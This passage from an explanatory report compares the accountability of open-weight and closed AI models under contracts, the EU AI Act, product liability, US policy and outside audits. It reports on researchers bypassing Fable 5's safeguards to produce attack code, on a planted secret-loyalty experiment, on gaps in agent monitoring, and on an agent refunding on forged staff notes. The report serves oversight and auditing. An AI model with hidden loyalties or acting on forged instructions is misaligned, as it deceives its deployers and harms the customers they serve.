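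A better survey would ask deployers which parts of a model they examined, who did the work and whether anything they found changed their decision. It should also ask customers of closed vendors the same questions, since some of them may test more thoroughly than companies that download a model and assume others have checked it.

### The missing incident rates

No published study compares how often companies have safety incidents with open and closed models. Without such a study, adoption figures can't show whether open models are safer or more dangerous. If millions of people use a model, it may be cheap and good enough for their work, but a rare failure could affect very few of them and still be serious.

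Even if researchers had a reliable count of incidents, the comparison between open and closed models would depend on whether they divided it by tokens or by companies. Suppose a gateway has 1,000 customers. All of them use closed models, and 125 also use open models, which handle 29% of the gateway's tokens. In one month, the customers report 40 incidents with closed models and ten with open ones. Closed models then have about 1.6 times as many incidents per token, but open models have twice as many per company that uses them.

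People also use open-weight and closed models for different work. In July, Anthropic collected more than 80% of what Vercel's customers spent on coding agents, while DeepSeek was growing fastest in personal assistants. An agent that can delete a company's files can cause harm in more ways than one that suggests recipes, regardless of which one has public weights. A fair comparison would need companies that use both kinds of model for the same job, with similar permissions and guardrails.

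It would also need companies to report their failures. A closed vendor can sometimes spot a problem across many customers, though it may not disclose it. If the broadband company runs its own copy of a model and finds that the agent has refunded the wrong people, the company may be the only one that knows.

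## Laws, contracts and outside audits: who answers for failures

If the broadband company's agent refunds or charges the wrong people, the customers will normally claim against the company, whatever model it uses. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a man whose grandmother had died that he could apply for a cheaper bereavement fare after his trip. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay him the difference. When he took the case to a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

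The tribunal didn't need to know who had built the chatbot or whether anyone could inspect it. Those questions matter later, when a company that has compensated its customers tries to recover the money from a supplier or a regulator wants to know what went wrong.

### Licences, support contracts and vendor terms

Asago and gpt-oss-safeguard are released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which provides software "as is". Contributors owe no damages, even for negligence, unless the law requires them to pay or they have agreed to in writing. But anyone who passes the software on may, at their own risk, sell a warranty or an indemnity for it, which is a promise to cover a customer's costs if someone else makes a claim against the customer. This is roughly how open-source companies such as Red Hat can sell assurance for code that other people wrote for free.

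The indemnities vendors offer are narrow, mostly covering claims that a product infringes a copyright or patent. Red Hat offers one for IBM's Granite models to customers who get them through Red Hat's AI products. In 2025, the standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic included similar protection for paying customers, but otherwise provided no warranty and capped most liability at what the customer had paid over the previous year.

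| | Apache 2.0 licence | Typical paid support contract | Typical closed vendor's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses from a wrong answer | No liability, as far as the law allows | Capped, often at about a year's fees | Capped, often at about a year's fees |
| Indemnity | None | Copyright and patent claims | Copyright and patent claims, often including the model's output |
| Right to inspect | Everything released | Everything released | Usually only reports that the vendor supplies |
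| Notice of changes | None, but a downloaded copy stays the same | Published support periods and security notices | Usually notice before a model's retirement, less often before smaller changes |

Suppose the broadband company pays a closed vendor £60,000 a year, and a faulty update causes the agent to overcharge customers by £500,000. The company could recover £60,000 at most, and only after proving that the vendor had broken a promise. With a free licence it would probably recover nothing. The closed vendor's contract offers more protection, but the company bears at least 88% of the loss either way.

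Audit clauses in software contracts often let the vendor check that the customer isn't using more than it has paid for, rather than letting the customer check the vendor. A large customer can negotiate better terms, such as access to test results, a fixed model version or a deadline for reporting incidents, but a small one generally has to accept the standard terms.

Terms can also change with each new model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began to require 30-day retention of customers' data so that it could investigate attacks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes this change as damaging to its relations with customers. Open developers change their terms too. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China (2026) notes that new licences from Chinese developers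 require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A company that already has an older version under a permissive licence can normally keep using it.

### What the EU AI Act exempts

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the systems companies build with them. Suppose the broadband company also has customers in Ireland, so the Act applies to its agent.

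A developer of a general-purpose model must normally keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. An open-source developer is exempt from the first two requirements if it releases the model under a licence that lets people use, change and share it, and publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use.

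The exemption has three main limits:

- It doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their developers must also test for serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights.
- A developer loses it by charging for the model. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 also rule out licences that forbid commercial use or require a separate agreement above a certain number of users. Some of the new Chinese licences would probably fail this test.
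- Open-source systems, as opposed to models, are exempt from the Act only if they are not high-risk, do nothing that the Act prohibits and don't fall under its transparency rules.

The exemption also has a drawback for deployers, because developers of smaller open models don't have to give them the information that closed developers owe their business customers. Popular open developers have disclosed very little about risks and safeguards, although the Act's drafters assumed that open release already provides a high level of transparency. The broadband company could get the weights of an exempt model and still have no legal right to learn how the model failed in the developer's own tests.

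The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed its rules for high-risk systems, which include AI used for recruitment and credit scoring. According to the law firm Steptoe, it did not delay the duties that already applied to developers of general-purpose models. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates, and the timetable in December 2026 is as follows:

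| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models; older models have until August 2027 |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency rules, including telling people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale before August; a ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
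| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices |

The broadband company must therefore already tell its Irish customers that they are talking to a machine, but the high-risk rules will not apply to a lender's credit-scoring system for another year.

The ban on sexual images is an unusual case of the law holding an open developer responsible for weak safeguards. It covers systems designed to produce such images, and systems that foreseeably produce them "without requiring significant technical modification" and lack adequate safeguards. Deleting one line of code was enough to remove Stable Diffusion's safety filter, and a court might well decide that this isn't a significant modification. The introduction to the amending regulation lets regulators consider how a developer distributes a system, including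 open-source release, when they judge what corrective action is reasonable after misuse. Nobody can withdraw a published model, so regulators may expect less of its developer after release and put more weight on the safeguards built in beforehand.

### When a company takes on a developer's duties

Under the Act, a company that builds an agent and puts it into service under its own name is the agent's "provider", the party with most of the duties. The broadband company is the provider even if it never changes the model. It has few duties as long as the agent only handles complaints and refunds, because that use is unlikely to count as high-risk.

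If the company instead bought a finished customer-service agent and later used it to decide which customers could pay for a phone in instalments, it would become the provider of a high-risk system, because assessing creditworthiness is a high-risk use. A company also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

When another company turns an AI system into a high-risk one, the European Union's amended Article 25 requires the original provider to supply technical documentation, tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes, and give it access for testing. The law therefore requires structured access, but not publication. The duty disappears if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Any provider can add a sentence saying so, and many presumably will.

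The Act also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts, covering the information and technical access that the provider needs. Suppliers of free open-source tools are exempt, but developers of general-purpose models are not, even if the model is open-source. The broadband company would therefore not need an agreement with the developers of RAMPART or a similar tool, but it might need one with the developer of an open-weight model. It is hard to see how this will work for a model that people download anonymously millions of times a month. These rules don't apply until December 2027, so regulators have a year to explain how such agreements would work.

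Changing a general-purpose model can also make a company the provider of a new model. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Suppose the developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, and the broadband company fine-tunes it with three passes through 50,000 old chats of 1,000 tokens each. That is 150 million tokens, or about 0.001% of the original training. Even a company that exceeded the threshold would have a model developer's duties only for what it had changed.

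This threshold spares ordinary businesses a lot of paperwork, but it measures effort rather than danger. Even a little fine-tuning can undo much of a model's safety training. The company would still be responsible for the agent as a whole, but the AI Act's requirements for most agents aren't demanding.

Responsibility for enforcement is split as well. Steptoe explains that, with some exceptions, the EU's AI Office supervises a system when the same company or group developed both the system and its underlying model. If the broadband company builds its agent on another company's model, an Irish authority would generally supervise the agent and the AI Office would supervise the model. If a fault came partly from each, the two regulators could end up examining different parts of the same problem.

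### The Cyber Resilience Act and product liability

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act deals more directly with the problem of neglected code that Heartbleed exposed. It places most duties on manufacturers, meaning businesses that put software or connected devices on the market under their own name. A manufacturer must check the open-source components it uses, keep an inventory of components and fix vulnerabilities for a support period, normally at least five years. If it finds a flaw in an open-source component, it must tell the maintainer and share any fix it writes.

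Volunteers who contribute to open-source projects without making money from them have no duties under the Act. "Open-source software stewards" fall between volunteers and manufacturers. These are organisations, such as foundations, that provide lasting support for open-source software meant for commercial use. They must have a documented security policy, cooperate with regulators and report certain problems. Regulators can't fine stewards, but they can fine manufacturers up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

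An organisation can have different roles for different software. Red Hat is the manufacturer of the products it sells, while a foundation that hosts a shared project is probably that project's steward. If the broadband company gives its Irish customers a phone app containing the refund agent, it is probably the manufacturer of the whole app, including every open-source package inside. It can't pass a manufacturer's responsibility to the maintainer of a package like LiteLLM.

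Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027. The Act concerns security flaws in software, so it doesn't help a customer whose refund an AI agent wrongly refused. Its definition of software refers to computer code, so it is unclear whether it covers a file that contains only model weights. A high-risk AI system that meets the Act's security requirements will also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

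Injured customers may get more from the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. It exempts free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such software into its product is liable for any defects in it. If faulty software makes a router overheat and start a fire, the householder can claim from the router's manufacturer without proving negligence, and no contract term can remove that right. If the claim is plausible, the court can also order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. This may help the claimant more than a published model would. But the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as those from a wrong bill.

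### US policy on open-weight models

The United States has no comparable federal law on AI models. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary review in which developers can let officials examine their strongest models for up to 30 days before launch (*White House to host meeting on new AI review regime*, 2026).

The White House's AI vetting plan doesn't seem to cover open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy, who said it would focus on the top products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as covering open-weight models made by US companies.

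Outsiders can't check the exact wording of the White House's AI framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the framework was finished in August, the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that it was still unpublished on 10 September. So if a developer announces that its model went through the review, a deployer can't tell what the model has passed.

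The case for exempting open models is that they have generally been less capable than the best closed ones and that a review could burden small developers. But a review before release is most valuable for open models, because nobody can recall them afterwards. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, the government can still act after its release, as it did in June.

American officials have been more worried about Chinese open-weight models. In August the White House was considering banning them despite protests from Nvidia and other technology companies, according to *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026). By November the administration was discussing a milder plan to require companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, describes this as a "name and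 shame" campaign and says that officials had so far not restricted Chinese AI companies.

It would affect companies such as Airbnb, whose customer-service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Airbnb told Reuters that it uses a limited number of Chinese models, all open-source, and runs them through approved American providers that keep its data separate. Reuters' parent company, Thomson Reuters, uses a version of Qwen that it has substantially retrained and runs on its own infrastructure.

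Running a Chinese model on American servers keeps customers' data away from its developer and prevents the developer from altering the copy, but it doesn't rule out behaviour that somebody trained into the model. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect, and the experiment with a planted secret loyalty suggests that such behaviour is technically possible. An American model with unpublished training data could also have hidden behaviour. The developer's nationality may affect how likely tampering is and whether a court can reach the developer, but the deployer has the same means of checking either model.

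The committees also argue that people can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Cursor, an AI tool for programmers, built its Composer 2 model on a version of the Chinese model Kimi. A buyer who doesn't know which model a product contains can't look up that model's known flaws, so an inventory of models would be useful whatever country they come from. The committees' case is harder to assess where it rests on classified briefings, and they openly call for action against Chinese technology in their foreword.

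Under a disclosure rule aimed only at Chinese models, Airbnb's guests would learn which country the model came from, but not whether Airbnb had tested the agent or what happens if it gets their refund wrong.

### The June 2026 suspension

A government order in June 2026 reminded companies that rent closed models of their own exposure. Anthropic had released two new models on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, and Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for selected security partners. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff.

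Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. An American company with only American staff lost access too. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce working attack code. Anthropic replied that several weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. This is the company's own account, but outsiders could repeat the comparison on the open model.

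The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to search for and address security risks, tell officials about malicious use, and help write standards for later models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

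A company with its own copy of an open-weight model would have kept working throughout. At the broadband company, which receives 10,000 messages a day, an outage from 12 June to 1 July would have affected about 180,000 messages. The problem was not confined to one vendor. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

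However, Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so most customers could go back to the model they had used the week before. The companies most at risk were those whose software automatically switched to the newest model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to find every tool that called the suspended models, directly or indirectly, and to check whether a replacement needed new testing or approval. Users of closed models can get much of this protection. The broadband company could keep a second model ready, from another vendor or on its own servers, and run its forged staff notes through both models before it needs the second one.

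A company that uses open weights is still subject to the law. If the government banned Chinese models, an American company would have to stop using its copy of Qwen even though the file still worked. But it could keep using the model until its own lawyers told it to stop, and it might get time to replace it.

The suspension is also evidence that somebody can hold a closed developer to account. Within three weeks of the order, Anthropic had explained itself to the government, changed its safeguards and lost access to its market for a time. If the Amazon researchers had found the same weakness in a downloaded model, no order could have put the new classifier on every copy. But the government did a poor job of holding Anthropic to account. By Anthropic's account, the government's letter gave no specifics about the danger, and the company had received only verbal evidence. Customers who wanted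 to know whether Fable 5 had been unsafe had to rely on either the government, which wouldn't explain its reasons, or Anthropic, which was defending its own product.

### Outside checks on closed developers

The strongest alternative to openness is to give a few competent auditors structured access and require the vendor to act on what they find. The vendor could fix a flaw for every customer at once, and criminals would get neither the weights nor the details of the flaw.

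Such access can also extend beyond the model. In 2026, outside reviewers with deep access found gaps in the system that OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. The gaps were in the company's internal procedures and software, so nobody could have found them by examining downloaded weights.

Most customers see something weaker, such as a system card, which a developer publishes at release to describe a model and its safety tests. Leading closed developers disclose more about risks than the most popular open ones do, but a system card is still the developer's own account. The developer chose the tests, and a customer can usually repeat only those that work with black-box access.

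Certification brings in an outside auditor, but the auditor often examines the company's management rather than the model. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. An auditor checks that the organisation assesses risks, assigns responsibilities and follows its own procedures. This helps a buyer who wants to know whether anyone will deal with a complaint, but a certified vendor can still sell a model that acts on forged staff notes. The AI Act's conformity assessments will cover the systems themselves, though providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems will be allowed to assess their own.

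It also matters who chooses and pays the auditor. Cen and Alur distinguish between internal auditors, who work for the company; external auditors, whom it hires; and third-party auditors, such as regulators and journalists, whom it doesn't hire. They give examples of laws meant to keep hired auditors honest. New York City requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools every year, with a public summary. The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms, bars the same auditor from continuing for more than ten years in a row, and allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. No general requirement of this kind applies to the broadband company's model vendor.

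An audit also needs a rule for inconclusive evidence. Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a statistical test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption and whoever disputes it has the burden of proof. Suppose a refund agent is acceptable if it pays out on no more than 1% of forged staff notes, and the auditor tries 300 such notes, accepting a 5% risk of a wrong verdict.

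| Payouts in 300 attempts | If the vendor must prove the agent is safe | If the auditor must prove it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Passes | Passes |
| 1 to 6 | Fails | Passes |
| 7 or more | Fails | Fails |

An agent that paid out on six notes, twice the permitted rate, would pass under one presumption and fail under the other. A buyer who reads that a vendor "passed an independent audit" needs to know which presumption the auditor used and what access they had.

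Fable 5 illustrates both the value and the limits of such checks. Before its release, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat its safeguards. The Amazon researchers still found a technique that Anthropic had to block. Anderson observed that a new tester often finds new bugs quickly. This seems to hold for closed models too, which is a reason to invite many groups of testers instead of one. Anthropic also says that government researchers tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That verdict comes from Anthropic's own announcement, and it would be more convincing if the researchers had published their methods and results themselves.

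### What each route lets a deployer verify

The broadband company can test its finished agent by attacking it, whichever supplier it chooses. What else it can check for itself depends on the supplier.

| Route | What the company can verify for itself | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights under a free licence | How this exact version behaves, before and after fine-tuning, and that it hasn't changed | The training data and the developer's private tests, unless published |
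| Open software with paid support | The code, each fix and how quickly it arrives | That the supplier found and repaired the most serious flaws |
| Closed model on standard terms | How the hosted model responds today | That it will respond the same way next month, and everything inside it |
| Closed model with an outside audit | The same, plus the auditor's methods and independence if the report gives them | The auditor's findings |
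| Certified vendor | That the certificate is genuine and what it covers | That the procedures work in practice |

Open weights let a company check the most, but only if it has staff who can do it. A company without such staff might be better served by a closed vendor with a demanding auditor, provided the company can read the audit report and the contract obliges the vendor to fix what the auditor finds.

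The broadband company may be able to have both open weights and an outside audit. An open-weight developer that can't publish its training data, perhaps for copyright or privacy reasons, could still let an independent auditor search the data for planted examples and leaked customer records. The company could then test the weights itself and read the auditor's report.
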